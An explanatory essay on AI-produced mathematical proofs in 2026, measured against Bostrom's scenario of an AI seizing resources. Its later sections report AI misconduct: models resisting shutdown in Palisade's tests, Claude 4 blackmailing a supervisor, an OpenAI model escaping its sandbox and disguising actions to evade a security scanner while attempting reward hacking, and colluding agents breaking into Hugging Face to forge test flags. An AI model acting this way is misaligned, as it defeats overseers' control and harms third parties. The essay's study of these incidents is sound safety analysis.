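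The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, which is 130,000 times Epoch's limit for one attempt at an unsolved problem. The whole effort, including the other problems, used about 300 billion. OpenAI's account doesn't state a cost or any limit on tokens, time or money. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* puts the cost of computing for the Millennium problems at millions of dollars. That is plausible, since 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens.

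Researchers steered the run throughout. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try varied approaches. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. When training produced a better version of the model, they moved the agents to it.

A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge reported on 6 October that the Lean proof does not match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the manuscript. OpenAI answered that its models may have found two proofs. If Hansen is right, Lean's check supports the announced theorem but not the 166-page manuscript, which mathematicians still have to check.

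### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. OpenAI sorted the results into 372 families, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of manuscripts is not the number of problems solved.

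OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, which is why Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives a lower number. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, a Czech report based on the New York Times, gives 377 results without explaining the difference from 372.

The ratio of 372 to 4,000, about 9%, is not a reliable success rate, because families are not the same as problems and because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes. The company did not say which problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked it to publish those too.

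OpenAI says that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful public service. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that this figure compares amounts of computing, and doesn't mean that a subscriber could reproduce a result in an afternoon. Some reports misread it as elapsed time. The average also covers only published results. If each of the 372 families counts as one result, together they took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours. If the model had spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would have been 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each published family. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which total is closer to the actual figure.

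According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, whereas thousands of agents worked on Navier–Stokes. The prompt told the model that even for an open problem "the intention is that you should resolve it" (quoted in Zvi (2026), *New Math from OpenAI*). Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not release the computing time for individual problems. It also quotes Sutherland's advice to treat claims about a single agent as unverified until others can use the model.

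### A strip without zeros

The result that drew the most attention is OpenAI's claim, in a manuscript, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Because the non-trivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, none of them would have a real part below 1/8 either. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region that keeps getting thinner farther up the plane, so they could not rule out zeros arbitrarily close to a real part of 1.

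The claim falls well short of the Riemann hypothesis. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it would limit the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to about x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to about x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, these limits are 10¹⁴ and 10⁸, so the weaker one is a million times larger. Even so, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who had done this would receive an instant Fields Medal.

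The Free Press Journal lists this result among the exceptions to OpenAI's usual procedure and adds that people edited the text to make it easier to read. Its cost therefore can't be inferred from the three-hour average, and OpenAI has not disclosed it. Mathematicians had not confirmed the result when it was released. Alpöge's proof in November has since shown that the statement is true, because if all the zeros have a real part of one half, none can have a real part above 7/8. OpenAI's argument could still contain a mistake.

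### Which of the results people have checked

Lean's kernel had checked only part of the October release. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the 372 (34%) had Lean code at first. Techno-Science later put the share at about 42% of main results, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure on 29 November. The increase may come from proofs that OpenAI added or from a different way of counting.

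The three withdrawn manuscripts shared a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports, citing Retraction Watch, that OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but expects errors, some perhaps serious, in those without Lean code. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

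International Business Times and Exame both report that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI had consulted, advised on how to publish the results and did not endorse the proofs. Engadget's statement that the group confirmed the results seems to be a misunderstanding.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast any program can solve certain problems, and the company says it verified this proof in Lean. Another settles, in any number of dimensions, the Kakeya conjecture on the smallest space in which a needle can point in every direction. OpenAI also claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. This is one part of another Millennium problem, but a committee of five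 physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until it is convinced. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* gives no figure for the computing used for any of the three.

| Task | System | Limit set in advance | Computing or time used | Outcome and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Undisclosed | Up to three days on a problem; computing undisclosed | Four of six problems; AlphaProof's proofs passed Lean |
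| Olympiad, 2025 | OpenAI language model | Two sessions of 4.5 hours, no tools; computing limit undisclosed | Undisclosed | Five of six; three former medallists graded it |
| Olympiad, 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Two sessions of 4.5 hours; computing limit undisclosed | Undisclosed | Five of six; official coordinators graded it |
| Unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | OpenAI internal model | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Disproved; others later put the proof into Lean |
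| Jacobian conjecture, July 2026 | Alpöge with Claude Fable 5 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Explicit counterexample |
| Ten open problems, August 2026 | Early GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed | About $2,000 for the solutions; failures undisclosed | Ten results; at least one drew heavily on earlier papers |
| 68 Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | $300 and 72 hours each | $218 and $247 for the two solutions | Two solved; comparator accepted both |
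| Same conjectures, extra attempts | GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | Larger, varying budgets | Over $220,000 in all | Five solved in total; comparator accepted them |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | About 10,000 OpenAI agents | Undisclosed | 88 hours, 130 billion tokens; exact cost undisclosed | Breakdown proved in Lean; paper and Lean code differ |
| About 4,000 problems, October 2026 | OpenAI internal model | Undisclosed | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per published result; failures undisclosed | 372 families of results; about 42% of main results in Lean |
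| Zeros of the zeta function, October 2026 | OpenAI internal model | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None above 7/8 claimed; proof unconfirmed at release |
| Three results of 26 October 2026 | OpenAI models | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | One verified in Lean, by OpenAI's account; one proof withheld |

### Who enlarged the budgets

Epoch's staff chose to go beyond $300 in their extra attempts on the Erdős conjectures. OpenAI increased its spending by far more after hearing a rumour. The company says it heard on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and that it started its agents on all the open ones the same day. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI spent the millions only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one.

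The rumour was wrong, but OpenAI had committed the computing because it believed that a competitor was ahead. It later connected the rumour with Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity but not Navier–Stokes. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI heard about their method and then used its model to finish the work. OpenAI denies having seen their work, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as a question of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work.

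Tao concluded from the episode that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted. On 29 September the advisory group tried to restrain such efforts by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematics on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI released the October manuscripts a week later and said that it would keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics.

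The agents also got more computing because of their progress. Nearly 100 of them had worked for about 50 hours on an easier version of the fluid problem, without viscosity or outside force, and surprised the researchers by solving it. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. According to the company, its researchers made that decision, so the agents were given the extra computing and didn't have to take it, which is roughly how Drexler expected AI to gain resources.

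## How was the Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026?

Levent Alpöge announced his proof in a four-page note on his website on Friday 20 November 2026, six weeks after OpenAI's October release. He published the proof itself only as Lean code, which anyone with a large enough computer can check without taking his word for it. It is harder to establish how he and Claude found the proof, because nearly everything known about that comes from the note, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude.

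### The attempt in August

Claude had already tried the problem once and failed. In August Anthropic published a smaller result about the zeta function, which Claude had found when asked to resolve the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other Claude agents vet its approaches. The people overseeing it did little more than encourage it, for example by telling it to "keep going".

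The August result increased the share of non-trivial zeros that mathematicians can prove lie on the line at one half. MathWorld's *Riemann Hypothesis* recounts that a team had passed 5/12 in 2020. James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, told Scientific American that these approaches offered no pathway to the hypothesis itself. Even a share of 100% would allow exceptions, just as perfect squares make up 0% of whole numbers although there are infinitely many of them. The November proof seems to have taken a different route, so Maynard may well have been right about the August result.

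The August run is closer to the thought experiment than the successful run is in one respect, because someone asked an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis and it couldn't do so with the resources it had. An agent that cared only about the answer would have had its strongest reason to look for more machines at that point. By Anthropic's account, people urged Claude to continue, and it volunteered to write up a partial result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then examined the work.

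The public record of that run is incomplete, however. Anthropic released an annotated transcript of one of the agents without the model's private reasoning, so readers can see only how long each silent interval lasted. Claude wrote the annotations. The transcript is much better evidence of what the agent did openly than of why it did it.

### Six weeks in autumn

Alpöge, a number theorist, writes that he had been planning for this problem since he was a student, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). His note includes a timeline that he says Claude compiled. It runs from "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October to "GRH" on 16 November. GRH is the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the hypothesis to a wider family of functions. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge and Claude tried various methods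 between those dates, turned to the distribution of the primes on 20 October, and made the decisive advance on 15 November by combining several techniques.

Commentators disagree about the first entry. Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks it refers to an OpenAI announcement that day, whereas International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes the whole list as mathematical steps in Alpöge's work with Claude. If Zvi is right, 6 October is the date of an outside event that prompted the work. Either way, Alpöge and Claude went from the first listed idea to the finished result in 41 days.

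The longest passages Zvi quotes from the note describe how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge writes that he had Claude combine two quite different ideas from a toy setting (a simplified version of the problem), then guided Claude to the real situation that resembled it. After that, Claude "began to leave me in awe". He says that tens of surprising steps followed, and describes one, which concerns the length of a chain of mathematical operations.

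Reports differ slightly on who deserves credit for that step. Freedom Bunker attributes the whole chain to Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* attributes the chain to Alpöge and only its length to Claude. Alpöge's wording is closer to the second version, since he writes that earlier ideas "led us" to examine such chains and that Claude suggested how long to make them.

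His description of the mathematics that he credits to Claude may also be unreliable. In a footnote reported by Hindustan Times, he admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts, and that his description of them relies on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". His account of what he asked for and which direction he chose is probably reliable, but his account of what Claude contributed comes partly from Claude. He doesn't state in the note which version of Claude he used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

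Late on Sunday 15 November, Alpöge messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and eventually asked whether he could announce a proof. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) explains that the company was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Alpöge released the proof a day after the company sold the shares. He writes that "there was a constraint to respect" and that the company's leadership shared his view of how to proceed. He calls the timing "horrible" and rejects any cynical explanation of it.

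### The idea behind the proof

Alpöge calls his argument a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969. Stepanov proved a statement like the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, number systems in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His method relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at the same point. For example, (x − 4)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at x = 4. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting a zero of multiplicity m as m zeros, so if it has a zero of multiplicity m at every point of a set, the set contains at most d/m points. Constructing such a polynomial with a small d and a large m therefore puts a tight limit on the number of points.

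A polynomial with a repeated zero has a derivative that is also zero there, so calculus can test for multiplicity. Whole numbers have no derivatives, but Alpöge writes that finding multiplicity among them is something like differentiating them. In place of the derivative he uses the theta lift, an operation that turns one automorphic form (a highly symmetrical function) into another. Each lift in a chain imitates one unit of multiplicity. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a million when X = 10¹².

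The mathematician Jon Keating has compared the approach with a nineteenth-century argument by Pafnuty Chebyshev, according to MathWorld. Chebyshev's argument is short enough to follow with numbers. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 objects from 20, and

184,756 = 4 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19

Every prime between 10 and 20 divides this number, which is smaller than 4¹⁰, or about a million. The product of those primes must therefore also be smaller than 4¹⁰. The same reasoning shows that for any n, the product of the primes between n and 2n is below 4ⁿ. This argument limits how many primes there can be without finding any of them, by comparing a number's size with how many primes divide it. Alpöge's proof makes a comparison of this general kind for families of automorphic forms.

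A simplified calculation shows how a chain of √x lifts could lead to a square root in the answer. Suppose that m lifts limit the error in the count of primes to

x/m + m

where the first term shrinks as the chain gets longer and the second is the cost of keeping a longer chain under control. This sum is smallest when m = √x, and its value is then 2√x. The real estimates are much more complicated, but they also set a gain from lengthening the chain against a cost that eventually overtakes it.

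The result is an upper limit of roughly x^(1/2) on how far a weighted count of prime powers can rise above its expected value. MathWorld gives the exponent as 1/2 + ε, where ε can be any positive number. The limit doesn't prevent the count from falling far below that value. For each ε, the proof requires the limit only on stretches from some number Y to Y^(3/2), such as from a million to a billion, with Y as large as one likes.

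A theorem that goes back to Edmund Landau implies that a zero to the right of the line at one half would make the count swing both above and below its expected value by more than the limit allows. The upper limit therefore rules out such zeros, even though it doesn't restrict downward swings. The zeros come in mirror pairs, so there can be none to the left of the line either.

The same argument proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers the zeta functions of all number fields, is still open, but Alpöge expects to prove it "with more time".

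### How people checked it

The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge also tried to produce a version in ordinary language, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, someone working full time would need about twenty years to read it. He judged it unreadable and released only the Lean code.

Claude had written at this scale before. Anthropic describes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude began on 7 August, with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, including some 2.5 million lines of program-generated boilerplate. Such enormous line counts seem to be partly due to the way machines write Lean. On 25 November a group led by L. Sernau released two rewrites of the Riemann proof, a compact one of 76,149 lines and a more readable one of 299,902. The compact rewrite is about 228 times shorter than the original, though the comparison isn't exact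 because the rewrites' counts leave out blank lines and comments.

People also had to confirm that the theorem was in fact the Riemann hypothesis. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had helped to add the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports that this work included a formal statement of the hypothesis. That statement had existed for more than a year before Alpöge and Claude proved it, so they couldn't have worded it to suit their proof. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the statement, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.

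A proof can also fail by assuming what it should prove. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who had asked OpenAI to publish its failures, searched for hidden assumptions and found only Lean's three standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo searched separately and found that each of the five theorems he examined relied on the same three axioms.

Lean's own kernel and three other programs then checked the individual steps. Nanoda, which is written in Rust, a different language from the kernel's, took about 27 minutes and 42 seconds. Con-leche took about 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Lean4lean initially reached a limit on computing steps in five of the files, but all five passed after Sutherland raised the limit.

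Mint reports that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers also worked on an export of the library, a plain record of its logical steps, so if the model had put malicious code in the original files to deceive the people checking its work, that code could not have run.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the formal statement of the hypothesis and its proof, declaring "full confidence" in the result. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed their joint announcement. By then dozens of people had rebuilt the code without finding an error, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. This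 overlooks the possibility of a mistake in Mathlib's definitions, which no checker would have caught, but mathematicians had used and reviewed those definitions for other purposes.

Bostrom's agent would still find reasons to continue, but people reduced the remaining doubt with about 31 minutes of computing in total by nanoda and con-leche. If each checker had an independent 1% chance of missing an error, both would miss it once in 10,000 cases. A third checker of the same quality would reduce that to one in a million. The true figures are unknown, and the chances are not fully independent because all the checkers implement the same logic. Still, a few hours of computing clearly removed most of the doubt that computing could remove.

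*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November, a day after the certification, some of Sutherland's procedures were still running, including a repeat check of the full export by Lean's standard kernel. He later checked both of the shorter editions. The two communities had accepted the proof before all this checking was finished because they already had enough evidence. But Sutherland and the Lean community had no part in finding the proof, so their decision to stop is not evidence that Claude would have been satisfied.

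### What mathematicians have yet to settle

Almost nobody doubts the result. Maynard told the New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of it even from the first reports, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. People were more surprised by the speed than by the conclusion. Terence Tao had said 35 days before the announcement that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050 as a possible date.

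Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it line by line, and in doing so they learn why the theorem is true. In this case a computer checked the proof before they understood it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he didn't yet understand the proof, but that he expected to be convinced because a computer is "way pickier than I am". *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026), on an unrelated problem, distinguishes two meanings of formalising a proof. The first is to clarify each construct and argument until humans and machines can both read them. The second is only to obtain code that verifies the final statement. Alpöge's release was of the second kind, and he has said that he intends to write the argument up properly.

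Rubinstein has begun this work with a draft exposition for the zeta function alone. It derives the location of the zeros from the limit on primes, but it takes the arithmetic estimates behind that limit from the Lean code without reproving them. Those estimates use the chains of theta lifts, the part of the proof that mathematicians understand least and that Alpöge credits most to Claude. Understanding AI notes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere. Mathematicians had valued the problem largely because they expected a solution to require such ideas.

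The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules allow it to consider a proof for a prize only after the proof has appeared in a qualifying outlet, mathematicians have generally accepted it, and at least two years have passed since publication. Even a proof published that month could not be considered before November 2028. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the announcement historic but expected the way to "a place of real understanding" to be long and difficult.

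A second claim appeared a few hours after Alpöge's release, when the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and had shared with colleagues months before. Masullo proposes a proof for Hecke L-functions over number fields, a family that includes the functions in the extended hypothesis. A complete version would therefore go further than Alpöge's, but the draft is far from complete. MathWorld reports that a group of readers found gaps in the argument, including in the proof of a formula it relies on, and used Lean to confirm counterexamples to some of its intermediate statements. The conclusion could still be true, but Masullo would need another way to reach it.

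### What the work consumed

No figures have been found for the machines, money, tokens or number of agents that Alpöge and Claude used between 6 October and 16 November. No description has been found of Claude's tools, or of whether it had internet access. Anthropic didn't respond to the Associated Press's request for comment on the proof. The August run used 60 agents, but that number is no guide to the autumn work, since Anthropic may have used a different model and arrangement.

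The library's size is little help in estimating what the proof cost. At four bytes per token, its roughly 1.3 gigabytes come to about 325 million tokens, or one four-hundredth of what OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. Writing that many tokens once would cost about $3,250 at $10 per million. But programs may have generated some of the text, and failed attempts usually account for most of the cost of finding a proof. The whole effort could have cost many times as much as the final text, and the published files wouldn't show it.

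Whatever the missing figures are, the work used hardware that people had already built by the autumn of 2026, so finding this proof didn't take computronium.

No account of Claude's conduct during those weeks has turned up either. Claude may have stayed within its limits, had no means of exceeding them, or exceeded them without anybody reporting it. It could probably do more than write text during the run, since it could hardly have produced 17 million lines of valid Lean without error messages from a program that ran them. Whether it worked in a sandbox or with a connection to other machines is unknown, so the proof is not evidence that Claude refrained from taking more than it was given.

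### The proof and the scenario compared

The table sets the case beside Bostrom's version of the story.

| Question | Bostrom's AI | The proof of November 2026 | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the goal? | The AI, as its final goal | Alpöge wanted the proof; what goals Claude had, if any, is unknown | Alpöge's note |
| Who planned? | The AI, including how to obtain matter and machines | Alpöge chose the direction; Claude supplied much of the later mathematics | Alpöge's note, partly from a machine-written summary |
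| Who allotted the computing? | The AI took it | Presumably Anthropic; the amount and any limits are unknown | Alpöge's job at the company |
| Who decided to stop? | Nobody; the AI goes on improving its certainty | Alpöge chose to publish; the Lean and Mathlib communities accepted the proof | Alpöge's note and the joint statement |

Alpöge had cared about the problem since childhood. For Claude, as far as anyone can tell, the proof was a task that a person had set. The case is therefore closer to Yudkowsky's version, in which someone makes a request, than to Bostrom's. This describes the arrangement between Alpöge and Claude, but doesn't establish what training had put into the model.

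The case most resembles the story in its planning. Alpöge brought Claude to a promising point rather than giving it a list of lemmas to prove, and Claude continued with methods he hadn't mastered, so for much of the proof no human fully understood the plan while Claude was carrying it out. But Alpöge describes only mathematical planning and mentions no plans by Claude involving computers, money or people. He may not have been able to notice any, because he knew much of the work only from a summary.

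The comparison is weakest on computing resources. Anthropic presumably decided how much computing to give the project, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes, but it is not known whether Anthropic set a firm limit, raised the limit repeatedly or set none, or whether Claude ever asked for more.

Alpöge stopped work and published an argument that was far longer than it needed to be, in mathematics he had not mastered, with the extended hypothesis still unproved. He said he could not live if he "waited even longer". He stopped because he wanted to tell other people, a wish that Bostrom's agent does not have. It is not known whether Alpöge, a software limit or the model itself ended Claude's last run on 16 November.

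## Have models taken more than they were given?

OpenAI and a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba have both reported agents that took access or computing nobody had granted them. One of the models involved had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. A common reply to the Riemann scenario is that language models now solve very hard mathematics and never try to get more computing, money or access than people give them, but these reports show that this is false of models in general. It is harder to establish whether any model has taken more than it was given while working on a famous theorem.

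### Who has checked the mathematics runs

A company that reports no resource-seeking may have searched the records of a run and found none, or it may never have searched. Its report is evidence of restraint only if it did search and the model could have taken something. A useful audit would list which machines and credentials the model could reach, what it did with them, and how the auditors searched the records.

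OpenAI's statement that it monitored and isolated its Navier–Stokes agents describes a precaution but doesn't show what the agents did. Anthropic's transcript from Claude's August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis covers only one agent and omits its private reasoning. The models in Epoch's Erdős test deserve little credit for staying within their limits, because the sealed container and the spending cap left them little choice.

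Developers assess their models for dangerous behaviour before release and publish the results in reports called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, meaning no new signs that the model acts against its developers' intentions. It also rates the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low. Alpöge said he had used Fable 5 to find his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but the rating applies to the model in general, so his run would still have to be examined separately.

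In an earlier risk report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered two dangers that resemble the scenario. The model might copy itself to machines outside the company's control, or an unauthorised copy might keep running inside the company. A model could do neither and still take something much smaller, such as an hour on somebody else's server.

It is unclear whether anyone has audited a major mathematics run for resource-seeking. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of work and from one experiment with very easy mathematics.

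### A shutdown notice during a maths test

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave 13 leading models a list of simple problems to solve in a sandbox. Each model ran a command to fetch the next problem. Partway through, it received a message that running the command again would shut the machine down. A model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the list. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more problems.

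Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the message added that it should comply even if this interfered with its current task, and in 2% when the message put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

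Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives very different figures for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The two accounts probably describe different conditions. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, but Palisade also tried putting them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and found more resistance there.

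Palisade considered two explanations, a drive to survive and ambiguous instructions, and thought that neither could fully explain the resistance. Google DeepMind's interpretability team favoured ambiguity. According to Thorstad, the team told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team explained that the shutdown was happening because a more capable system would replace the model. That result counts against a strong survival drive, since a model with such a drive would have had more reason to resist.

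A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's smaller model o4-mini. The original instructions already included a request to allow the shutdown even if the model had not finished, but it still resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so a small difference in the set-up may have contributed.

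Instructions modelled on DeepMind's brought the rate down to zero in another 100 runs. This doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the model resisted with probability p, the chance of seeing no resistance in 100 independent runs would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

which is about 5% when p is 0.03. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. BlueDot's participant also tested only one model and one way of shutting it down.

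Ambiguity convincingly explains why clearer instructions helped, but it explains the original behaviour less well, since "even if you have not completed the task" is fairly clear. Even if the models put the task first because they misunderstood, they still treated the shutdown as an obstacle and removed it. Bostrom expects an agent to pursue its own survival in the same way, as an instrumental goal. In his calculation, a clear order to put shutdown first works like a penalty for interfering that outweighs the value of the task.

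Thorstad objects that the experiment involved no serious harm, that a single study of a single task supports only narrow conclusions, and that most of the trouble came from Grok 4. The first two points are fair, and BlueDot's replication doesn't fully answer the second because it uses the same task. The third holds only for runs where the models were told to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

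Thorstad also describes an experiment with a clearer attempt at survival. Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It did not try to get a larger computer.

### The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture

OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Two months later, it disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the same model had bypassed its restrictions while working on other tasks. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

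One of the model's jobs was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then submitted its work to GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

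On another job, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which it wasn't supposed to see, and tried to recover them from the evaluation system. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that this was meant to get around the scanner. OpenAI doesn't report whether the model obtained the solutions. This was attempted reward hacking, because the model tried to copy a solution instead of finding its own.

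OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built tests from these failures. It also added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can pause a session. It had found that models remembered instructions less well during long runs, so it trained this one to remember them better. Forgetting could explain some broken rules, but it can't explain the scanner episode, because the model described the obstacle it was avoiding.

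The company then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, a computing resource the model had been using disappeared, and the model began logging in to the same user's other machines. It also tried to enter other employees' machines, but failed. OpenAI saw no good reason for this. The incident comes closest, of those reported for the model, to a search for more computing, although OpenAI doesn't report that the model ran any of its work on the machines it entered.

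OpenAI gives no rate for any of these incidents, so outsiders can't tell how unusual they were. It also doesn't say whether it examined the run that produced the Erdős result. That is reasonable to ask, because the persistence that helped the model with hard problems also led it to look for ways around its limits elsewhere.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 20 July OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it began restoring access to that model several weeks earlier. But between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a separate set of tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Both can be true if the statement covered only the restored deployment, but a clean record there is little evidence about other deployments.

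The most detailed account of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear whether the internal model is the one that disproved Erdős's conjecture.

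The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to attack a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that would prove it had succeeded. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked in the specified way, although they hadn't intended this. An agent that followed the rules could pass at most 60% to 70% of the tasks. It can't score on an impossible task by following the rules, so if only the score matters, any cheat with some chance of success is better.

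OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so the flags alone would have earned perfect scores.

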